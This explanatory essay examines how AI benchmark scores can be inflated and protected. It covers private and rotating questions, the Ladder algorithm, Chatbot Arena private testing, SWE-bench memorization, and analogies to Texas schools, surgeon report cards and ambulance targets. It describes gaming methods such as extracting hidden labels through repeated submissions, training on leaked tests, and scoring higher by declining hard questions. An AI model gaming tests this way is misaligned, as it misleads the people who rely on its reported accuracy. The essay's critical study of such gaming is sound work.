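A system that has memorized the answers to a test scores well under any penalty for errors, and its accuracy and hallucination rate do not reveal the memorization. Some researchers and publishers therefore focus on protecting the test. They think a publisher can safely announce every score as long as the questions are private and fresh and someone other than the system's developer runs the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its Intelligence Index based on private, held-out material to 40% to make gaming harder. In October, it raised the share to 60% with version 5.

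### What each protection blocks

Keeping questions private stops developers from training on them, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that happen to contain them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an informal test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but memorized solutions would explain the result. Developers can still prepare for the topics of private questions. An automated agent wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources, and a developer could build a similar agent to write thousands of practice questions from the same kinds of material.

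Replacing old questions limits the damage from a leak. A system that would get 60% on unseen questions scores 100% if it has memorized the whole test. If the publisher replaces half of the questions, the score falls to 80%, and if it replaces all of them, the score falls to 60%. Replacement used to be expensive because people had to write each question. Jackson and colleagues used an agent to produce the questions and needed people only to review and validate them. But the agent relied on GPT-5 to write, filter and revise the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family.

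A publisher with a large private pool of questions can also draw a random sample for each evaluation. Each test then exposes only part of the pool, and a developer can't easily tell whether its score rose because of a change it made or because of the draw. Truong and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Braverman and Garg that the best balance between accurate classification and effort wasted on gaming requires some randomness. But random draws make scores less precise. If a system gets 79% on a pool of 3,000 questions, its score on a random 500 of them has a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between two such systems, each tested on its own sample, has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than the one-point gaps at the top of the accuracy ranking.

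Manheim suggests choosing the metric after the work is done, so that nobody can tune the work to it. A publisher could collect the systems first and then decide whether a wrong answer loses one point or three. The questions could still state the penalty, so this method is compatible with open rubrics. Truong and colleagues describe a related scheme, from a 2018 paper by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. Workers respond by spreading their effort over several tasks. The scheme can work better than any transparent one if the workers dislike risk and know more than the employer about which tasks suit them. A developer that didn't mind risk would prepare for the average of the two sets of weights.

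Limits on submissions reduce the gain from testing many versions of a system and publishing the luckiest. When an independent body runs the test, developers cannot choose the instructions, the number of attempts or the results that flatter their systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, keeps the images in its face-recognition tests secret, tests every vendor in the same environment and has no commercial stake in the outcome. A private company may be less neutral. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data could resemble the tests and so give Scale AI's customers an advantage.

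### How scores leak information

Hidden answers can leak through the scores. In a typical Kaggle contest, competitors can see the test items but not the correct labels. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no items and the site reports exact scores. A competitor can change one answer and resubmit. If the score goes up by 1/4,000, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. By repeating this for each item, the competitor can learn every label in 4,001 submissions, including the initial one.

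Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs far fewer submissions:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

A random list that scores a little above 50% agrees with the correct labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. For *k* random lists and *n* items, the expected score of the final list is approximately

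Φ(√(k / (πn)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 500 lists and 4,000 items, this gives 57.9%. The competitor knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new items. Picking the luckiest of the 500 lists would have given only about 52.4%, so combining the scores leaks much more than selection alone. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the site rounds its scores to the nearest 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points here.

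This attack wouldn't work on AA-Omniscience, because a developer can't choose its answer to a question it has never seen. But the developer can still raise its score without seeing the questions, by changing the system and keeping the changes that help. Suppose it can have its system scored before release as often as it likes, and tries 20 small changes in turn. Each change switches the grade on 30 of the 3,000 questions, and each grade is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. None of the changes makes the system more accurate in general. If the developer keeps a change when the score rises and undoes it otherwise, each attempt adds about 2.2 correct answers on average. After 20 attempts, accuracy on the test has risen by about 1.4 points, all of it score inflation.

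### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give competitors less feedback. Before the contest, the organizer chooses a margin η, such as 1 percentage point. For each submission from a competitor, the Ladder algorithm then does the following (stated here for accuracy, where higher is better):

1. It computes the score on the hidden answers.
2. If this is the first submission, or if the score beats the competitor's best reported score by more than η, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and reports it.
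3. Otherwise it reports the previous best score again.

With a margin of 1 point, the developer in the example above would have learned nothing from its 20 attempts. Each change could add at most 30 correct answers, or exactly 1 point, which is not enough to produce a new score.

The reported score can't exceed 100%, so it can go up only about 1/η times, or about 100 times with a 1-point margin, however many submissions there are. Every other reply shows only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Blum and Hardt use this to count the possible sequences of replies. There are few enough that, on a sufficiently long test, probably none of the submissions they could lead to would get a very misleading score.

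They prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported score is close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With high probability the error is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test items. The guarantee holds even if the competitor uses every earlier reply to design the next submission. Under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that by 10, but on a test of 3,000 items it raises the Ladder's bound by only about 11%.

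The algorithm gives accurate scores only to submissions that beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt accept this because earlier papers proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score every submission once there are more than roughly n² of them.

The guarantee is also weak for a test as short as AA-Omniscience. With 3,000 questions, 100 submissions and the best choice of margin, the formula ensures with 95% probability only that the error is below about 23 percentage points. The Ladder does much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on 4,000 labels, scores under Kaggle's method became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. In the version they used, a new score has to beat the old one by one standard error of the difference between them,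 rather than by a fixed margin.

Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, and found only small changes among the top ten. Competitors had hardly overfitted to the test there, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm when it isn't needed. Rankings near the top may also mean little. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Blum and Hardt found that only the eighth- and ninth-placed submissions differed significantly from the first.

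A competitor with several accounts can get around the algorithm, which tracks each account's best score separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer with ten accounts would force the publisher to write about ten times as many questions. To prevent this, a publisher of an AI index would have to count all of a company's models and effort settings as one account.

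The Ladder would be a poor way to produce the public leaderboard of AA-Omniscience, because buyers want scores for small, cheap models and for new versions that are worse than the old ones. It is better suited to tests before release. A developer would learn only whether its latest version clearly beat its previous best, and the publisher would release a full score once the model was on sale.

### Public and private questions in version 1.1

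When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it kept some questions private and replaced all those it had already published. At launch, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models. This is only a baseline for detecting later leaks, because the company announced the new public questions together with version 1.1 on October 27, 2026, and none of those models could have trained on them after their release. The close agreement is also partly a result of how the company chose the questions, since it had "recalibrated" the public set to make accuracy, hallucination rate and overall performance consistent with the private one.

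Even with a correlation of 0.991, a model's public and private scores would typically differ by about 3 points if the net scores of the 86 models have a standard deviation of 25 points. A later gap of less than 6 or 7 points could then be chance. A system with a net score of 67 would have to memorize about a fifth of the public answers to create a gap that large, since it already knows most of them. A system with a net score of zero would need to memorize only about 7%, so the check detects memorization more easily in weak systems than in strong ones.

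The old public questions would be a better test of past leaks, because they had been online for nearly a year when the company removed them. If recent models did better on them than on the private questions of version 1, and models that predate the public questions did not, contamination would be the likely reason.

### When the test reaches the developer's servers

Comparing scores on public and private questions cannot detect a leak that affects both sets equally, and running the test could cause such a leak. Most leading systems run on their developers' servers, so the publisher has to send them every question, and a developer could log the entire test and train on it later. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose takers have limited memories and are unlikely to spread many questions.

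AA-Omniscience's questions would be fairly easy to find in such logs because Jackson and colleagues published the exact instruction that comes before each one. The logs would not include the reference answers, but someone with a search engine could find many of them.

Publishers have mostly relied on developers' promises to keep test questions confidential. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that contracts and agreements not to log have long kept outside test questions confidential at Google. SEAL goes further and blocks models that may already have been exposed to its questions through earlier tests. If anyone can download a model, a publisher can run it on its own computers so that the developer never receives the questions.

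Isaac and colleagues describe a technical way to keep test questions confidential when developers also keep their models secret. Previously, either the evaluator had to reveal its questions or the developer had to hand over the model. In their pilot, Google put a Gemini Flash Lite model and outside organizations' confidential tests into a protected computing environment. Google cannot see the questions, the evaluators cannot see the model, and both can verify this cryptographically. The partners include Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group.

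This protects the test much better than a promise would, but the environment runs on Google's own cloud, so evaluators have to trust that its security works as described. The pilot also covers only one model from one developer. A leaderboard would need similar arrangements with every company whose models it can't run itself, and a company that intended to cheat would have reason to refuse.

### Comparing scores after the questions change

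If a publisher can't rule out leaks, it can keep replacing questions, but then a higher score next year may only mean that the new questions are easier. The publisher can link two versions by running the same models on both. Artificial Analysis did this and found that net scores averaged 2 points lower on version 1.1.

However, adding 2 points to every new score would be a mistake. The median drop was only 0.6 points, so some models must have lost far more than the typical one. The drop also doesn't measure how much of the old scores came from leaked answers, because the company removed published questions and easy ones at the same time.

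Keeping some questions in both versions allows a more direct comparison. But the questions kept longest are the most likely to have leaked, because developers' servers have received them most often. A publisher could reserve a small set of shared questions and use it only when changing versions. This would limit their exposure but make the comparison less precise.

### What secrecy gives up

Outsiders can't correct mistakes in questions they have never seen. Jackson and colleagues describe a draft question that asked which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law". Many cases have, so they revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Their checks missed some questions that were ambiguous or contained errors, which they corrected in version 1.1.

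Such mistakes matter more as systems improve. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, a system that knew every fact and answered every question would get an accuracy of 98% and a net score of 96. For a system that now scores 79%, those errors could account for almost a tenth of its apparent failures. Anyone comparing the best systems by score would want to know which failures were real.

A public sample is a partial remedy. If outside experts checked 600 public questions and found 12 faulty ones, they could estimate that about 2% of the private questions were also faulty, give or take 1 percentage point, assuming the publisher had checked both sets equally carefully. The publisher could also release questions when it retires them, or let independent auditors inspect the current ones in confidence.

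The broader case for disclosure comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Security researchers now routinely look for flaws in other people's systems and publish them, usually after giving the owner time to fix them. The owner gets a better system, and other designers learn what to avoid. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defense, because the flaws remain and someone may find them anyway.

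Under this argument, a test's questions can stay private if everything else about the test is open. Even with a public cipher, the key stays secret, and its owner can replace it if it leaks. Private questions can play the same role. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing what an AI test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, but keeping the questions and answers private. They note that the SAT's publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. For an accuracy index, the equivalent would be a study of whether the scores predict how often customers get wrong answers.

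The comparison with a cipher is limited because a key can normally be used without showing it to an opponent, whereas running a test usually involves sending the questions to the company being tested. Supporters of full secrecy therefore think protecting the questions should take priority over letting others reproduce the results. Supporters of full openness reply that any hidden part favors people with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions.

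Truong and colleagues also want to keep some of the scoring private, including the rule for combining results, because developers can tune their systems to a known formula. This is harder to justify for an accuracy index, because a developer that doesn't know whether errors carry a penalty has less reason to teach its system to abstain. Manheim adds that people need prompt feedback if a metric is to guide their behavior, and that secrecy can make the metric seem unfair. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can be better when people respond to a measure by improving rather than by gaming it.

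To fix their systems' mistakes, developers also need to see some of them, and a total score does not show any. AA-Omniscience's public questions let developers see some mistakes without exposing the whole test. But the first public set was too small to give reliable results for individual subjects, so a company that wanted to know whether its system was weak in tax law would have had to write more questions itself.

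## Do published scores rise faster than the accuracy they stand for?

The four views disagree first about how much of a rise in published scores reflects better accuracy. If pressure to score well makes every index unreliable, scores should rise faster than accuracy wherever money or reputation depends on them. If the gap between scores and accuracy comes from leaked questions or a bad scoring rule, it should be small once a publisher has fixed those problems. Measuring the gap requires an audit measure of accuracy that nobody has a reason to raise.

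A gap between published scores and the accuracy they stand for can do three kinds of damage. In the invented example below, two systems each start with the same score on the index as on the audit measure.

| | System A, index | System A, audit | System B, index | System B, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Inflated level, same ranking | 75 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| Changed ranking | 65 | 65 | 75 | 60 |
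| Worse service | 70 | 55 | 65 | 50 |

If the scores are inflated but the ranking is correct, a buyer who picks the higher-scoring of two systems still gets the better one, but a hospital deciding whether either is reliable enough to use may decide wrongly. If the ranking changes, the buyer gets the worse system. If the service itself gets worse, everyone would have been better off without the index, which is what Campbell feared.

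### School tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills to graduate from high school, and the results affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students across the country. NAEP does not produce scores for individual students or schools, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

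Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. The TAAS gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd, and the NAEP gain only to the 55th. The NAEP gain was about two fifths of the TAAS gain, and much of the difference may have been score inflation. The gap was larger for students of color, who gained 0.15 standard deviations on NAEP, while Black and Hispanic fourth-graders gained up to 0.49 on the TAAS.

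Klein and colleagues did not know what caused the difference but thought narrow test preparation was a plausible explanation. Texas released the TAAS questions after each exam and wrote similar-looking ones for the next year. Students could practice the question types, terminology and graphics without becoming much better readers.

The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, so some of the gap may reflect skills that Texas taught and NAEP didn't measure. Students may have tried less hard on NAEP, but that would lower their scores in every year and shouldn't affect the gains. Other errors would make the true gap larger than it appears. Some students got nearly every TAAS question right and had little room to improve, which held down the TAAS gains. Texas also excluded a growing share of students with disabilities from testing, which may have raised its NAEP average.

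Some of the progress was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national improvement, although their TAAS gains were even larger. Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had praised the state's NAEP results earlier in 2000. The two studies, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes as seemingly contradictory, can both be right, because the earlier team compared Texas with other states after adjusting for student background, while Klein and colleagues compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP.

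The choice of test also affected comparisons between groups of students. On NAEP, white fourth-graders in Texas scored an average of one standard deviation higher in reading than black fourth-graders in 1998, a slightly wider gap than in 1994. On the TAAS, the state test, the gap was about half as large and had been shrinking.

Weaker evidence suggests that the TAAS ranked schools badly. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests, in science and mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the TAAS. The schools' results on these tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with their TAAS results. With 20 schools, a correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.5, but even that would be low for tests of similar skills. Among individual students, the correlations with the TAAS were much higher, at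 0.42 to 0.53, so the problem seems to lie in differences between schools. Some schools may have prepared their students for the TAAS far more than others. The 20 schools were all in one part of the state, though, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from them.

### Patients who never reached the operating table

In December 1990, New York began to publish hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that are not in the database. A surgeon can therefore improve a published rate by turning away patients who look worse in person than in the database.

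Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients who look alike in the database. Surgery carries a 1% risk of death for 80 of them and a 10% risk for the other 20. Without surgery, those 20 would face a 20% risk. If the hospital operates on everyone, it should expect 2.8 deaths and a published death rate of 2.8%. If it turns the 20 away, its published rate falls to 1%, but expected deaths among the 100 patients rise to 4.8.

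Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in a group of patients that hospitals could not choose. They used all elderly Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery, because a heart attack is an emergency and patients nearly always go to hospital if they survive long enough. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states over the same years.

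| Change linked to the report cards | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before treatment | 4% to 5% lower | No decline |
| Death within a year | 1.0 to 1.2 points lower | 0.45 points higher (uncertain) |
| Readmission with heart failure within a year | 0.1 to 0.3 points higher | 0.5 points higher |

Patients who had bypass surgery after the report cards were introduced were healthier to begin with, so looking only at them would suggest that the report cards saved lives, as earlier studies of New York had concluded. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates.

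Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions with heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points. These sicker patients did not get more bypass operations, and they got fewer angioplasties, which reopen blocked arteries. Healthier patients got more bypass operations but benefited only slightly. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

The evidence on deaths is less conclusive. Only about 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had bypass surgery in 1994, so even if surgeons had really reduced deaths among their patients by 1.2 points, the death rate among all heart-attack patients would have fallen by only about 0.2 points, too little for the study to detect reliably. The case that the service got worse therefore rests on the readmissions and the shift toward healthier patients, which are both much clearer in the data.

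After publication of the report cards began, teaching hospitals also treated a larger share of the most seriously ill patients, which would be a benefit if those hospitals were better at difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years, and that surgeons might improve their skills or leave the field over a longer period. They suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because this makes it harder for hospitals to choose their patients.

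An accuracy index would have the same weakness if it reported the share of *attempted* questions a system answered correctly. A system could raise its score by declining hard questions, including some it would have answered correctly. AA-Omniscience avoids this by calculating accuracy over all questions, whether or not the system attempted them.

### Ambulances that arrived in eight minutes

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. For years most missed it. In 2002 the government made the target central to its public star ratings, which graded each regional service, or trust, from zero to three stars. The chief executive of a zero-star trust could lose their job.

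Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, counted how many of England's roughly 31 trusts met each standard:

| Trusts meeting the standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
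| 95% of other calls within 14 or 19 minutes | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

The star ratings never included a target for reaching other calls within eight minutes, and the share reached in that time hardly changed. The standard of 14 minutes in cities and 19 in the countryside counted for less in the ratings than the main target, and the government dropped it for these calls in 2004. The last figure in that row covers the six months after that change.

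Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same eight-minute target for life-threatening calls as England, but did not use star ratings. In 2005–06 none of the three reached 60% of these calls within eight minutes. Wales responded to its failure by lowering its target to 65% and then to 60%. The comparison is good evidence that the star ratings changed England's reported response times, but it doesn't show whether ambulances arrived sooner or trusts recorded their arrivals differently.

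*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an inspectorate's study of recorded ambulance response times. Normally the number of arrivals falls fairly smoothly with each extra minute. In some trusts it spiked at the eight-minute target and was unusually low just after, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly late arrivals as on time. The inspectorate found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of trusts.

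Small changes of this kind can decide whether a trust meets a pass-or-fail target. A trust that receives 1,000 life-threatening calls might reach 700 within eight minutes and another 100 between eight and nine minutes. If staff take less than a minute off the recorded times for 50 of those late arrivals, the trust goes from 70% to 75% and meets the target. The health department estimated that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks, but changing the recorded times would not save any of them.

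Trusts also had some freedom to decide which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There was also room for disagreement about when the clock started. Some critics alleged that trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would raise the overall percentage but leave rural patients waiting longer.

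Real improvements also contributed. London's service raised its rate from 40% to 75.1% under a new improvement plan, and Essex bought vehicles and improved its staffing. Nobody had systematically audited the recorded times, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the national improvement was genuine.

Hospital emergency departments offer a better estimate because inspectors also surveyed patients. The government wanted patients to spend no more than four hours there. In 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting this target for 96% of patients, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had left within four hours. Imperfect memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points, so the official figure was probably too high. But waits had become shorter, since the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier.

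The pressure to meet targets also harmed patients whose care the targets did not cover. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to a parliamentary inquiry that Bevan and Hood cite, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

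### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The resulting ranking reflects preference rather than accuracy, since voters may prefer a wrong answer. But it gives developers many of the same incentives as an accuracy index, and it has led to the most detailed public dispute about how much they can gain from choosing what to submit.

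The site turns votes into scores with a method called the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses against others. If two models have scores of *A* and *B*, the first should win with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only one. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same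 leaderboard.

To see how much private testing could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the leaderboard's operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model that their internal tests had rated similarly. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

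The 17-point gap between the identical copies is consistent with chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is for a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models should typically differ by about 12. By the same best-of-ten calculation, a developer with ten identical copies and this amount of voting could expect the highest-scoring one to score about 17 points too high.

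The paper also contains a simulation, but its results are inconsistent. The summary of findings gives a boost of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more versions should give a larger boost, so the two figures can't both be right.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the true boost was around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is 0.9 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about 7 points on the leaderboard, so the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average. Arena added that this boost fades after release as new people vote.

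Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that the simulation confuses luck with real differences between the versions. For the best of ten to score 100 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce. Voters would have to really like some versions more than others, and the note argues that helping a developer find the best one is then part of a benchmark's job.

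Arena is right about luck, but its answer on real differences is less convincing. If one version of a model is better only at flattering voters, it will keep its lead as new votes come in. Only a measure other than votes can show whether it is better in other ways.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but the training had only limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has just 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is still the best evidence in the paper that a developer can raise this kind of score without making a model much better in general. Companies with more models on the site also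 collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena data.

In one reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and keep the other results secret. In a later reply, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

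Even a boost of 11 points, the operators' estimate, can change which company ranks first. Stanford HAI lists the leading companies' best scores in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. An extra 11 points would have moved either xAI or Google into first place. The dispute is therefore much more about the ranking than about the general level of scores. Nobody has shown which rankings private testing changed, because the scores of the unreleased versions remain private.

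### Leaked answers in current tests

Most AI benchmarks have fixed questions that can end up in training data, whereas Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day. Researchers can often show that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, but it is much harder to measure how many points this added to its score.

SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix real problems in open-source Python software. The original fixes are public, so a system that remembers one can get credit without working out the solution. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

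OpenAI also examined 138 problems that one of the strongest models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the automated checks rejected working solutions. Because memorization makes scores too high and faulty checks make them too low, the net error could be in either direction.

A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses some code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible, present this as a striking contrast, but they acknowledge that the new problems were deliberately longer and harder. The difference of nearly 50 points therefore doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the older scores. Measuring that would require new problems as hard as the old ones.

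Some researchers look for leaks without a second test. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to guess what it was. There are usually many possible wrong options, so a model that produces the exact wording has probably seen the question. Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial models could do this. They also cite a review of 55 contamination studies, which concluded that no existing detection method works reliably across kinds of leaks and models. Finding no contamination is therefore weak evidence that a test is clean, and a positive result does not show how much the leak raised the score.

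Independent tests sometimes produce lower scores than the developer's own. Stanford HAI notes several such cases. It also notes the accusation that Meta used specialized versions of Llama 4 to improve its rankings and may have trained the model on test data, which Meta denied. Lower independent scores are a reason for suspicion, but they can also occur because the independent testers used different instructions or less computing power.

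### New versions of old tests

The most direct way to measure score inflation is to make a new version of the test and compare the scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that had been the main test of image recognition for most of a decade. They collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, which looks at first like severe score inflation.

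But the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones, and gains on the old test came with slightly larger gains on the new one. If developers had gradually tuned their models to the old images, we would instead expect the newest models to have lost the most. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were probably just a little harder, in which case much of the drop was not due to inflated scores.

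In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise for GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, by writing more than 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests memorization. However, most of the leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

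A drop of 8 points for one model and none for another could easily have reversed their order in the middle of the table, but it would not have changed the broad conclusion about which models were good at arithmetic. Buyers comparing cheap models had more reason to worry about such drops than those choosing among the best.

Faulty questions in the old test can make such comparisons harder. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine benchmarks and reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K were invalid, against 2% in a set of mathematics questions from another test. The rate for GSM8K as a whole should be much lower, because the chart labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious.

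Evidence on more recent models is also fairly reassuring, but less direct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found little difference between advertised benchmarks and others, and AA-Omniscience's public and private questions gave nearly the same results at their launch. Neither comparison followed the same systems on both an index and a matched audit measure as pressure to score well on the index grew.

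Inflation may account for a smaller share of the gains in AI scores than it did in Texas, partly because AI systems have improved so fast. On version 1 of AA-Omniscience, the best net score rose by about 39 points in ten months. If leaks had added 5 of those points, seven eighths of the rise would still have been real. Texas students improved slowly in reading, and most of their score gain did not show up on NAEP. But 5 points would be more than enough to reorder the leading AI systems, which are often a point or two apart. Scores can therefore be a reliable guide to the general trend even if they rank the top systems in the wrong order.

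### A comparison that could settle the question

Each of these studies had a limitation. In Texas, the two tests covered different material. The ambulance inspectors had no second record of when ambulances arrived. The rebuilt versions of ImageNet and GSM8K each provided only one check on the original test, so they could not show whether a gap was growing.

A publisher of an accuracy index could do better at a modest cost:

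1. It writes twice as many questions as it needs and divides them at random, so that the index and the audit measure are equally hard apart from chance.
2. It runs the same systems on both sets at every major release, with the same instructions and grader.
3. It publishes the index as usual but gives only the average gap for the audit measure. It holds back each system's audit score until the developer has withdrawn that system, so that no company can advertise it.
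4. It repeats the comparison for several years and looks for changes in the gap.

With 3,000 questions in each set, a system that is 79% accurate would typically have a gap of about 1 point by chance. Some of that gap would come from one set being slightly easier, and that part would stay about the same each year if the questions didn't change. A gap that grew from 1 point to 4 would be a clear sign of inflation.

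The publisher would have to protect the audit questions at least as well as the index's private questions, ideally by running models on its own computers or in a sealed environment. Otherwise a developer could train on both sets, which would inflate both scores and keep the gap between them small.

This would detect leaks and tuning to particular questions, but not a developer's neglect of everything outside the 42 topics. To detect that neglect, the publisher would need a second audit set drawn from questions that customers actually ask, including ones in other languages and on other subjects. It should count every question, including those the system did not answer, so that a system could not improve its result by being selective, as the heart surgeons did.

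The results could help decide between these views. If the gap stayed near zero for several years while companies advertised their scores, it would be hard to argue that enough pressure makes any index unreliable. If the gap grew only on the public questions, protecting the questions better would probably be enough. If the index kept rising while accuracy on customers' questions stayed the same, secrecy would not have solved the problem, and the publisher would need to change what it measures.

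## Do additional indices restrain gaming or add targets?

If a score stops tracking what it is meant to measure, its publisher can add a second index to expose the problem. Developers may then give up tricks that the second index would reveal, or they may learn to raise both scores and neglect everything else. Federal ratings of American nursing homes provide a long record of what can happen. They combine outside inspections with figures that, for years, the homes reported themselves.

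### Five stars for nursing homes

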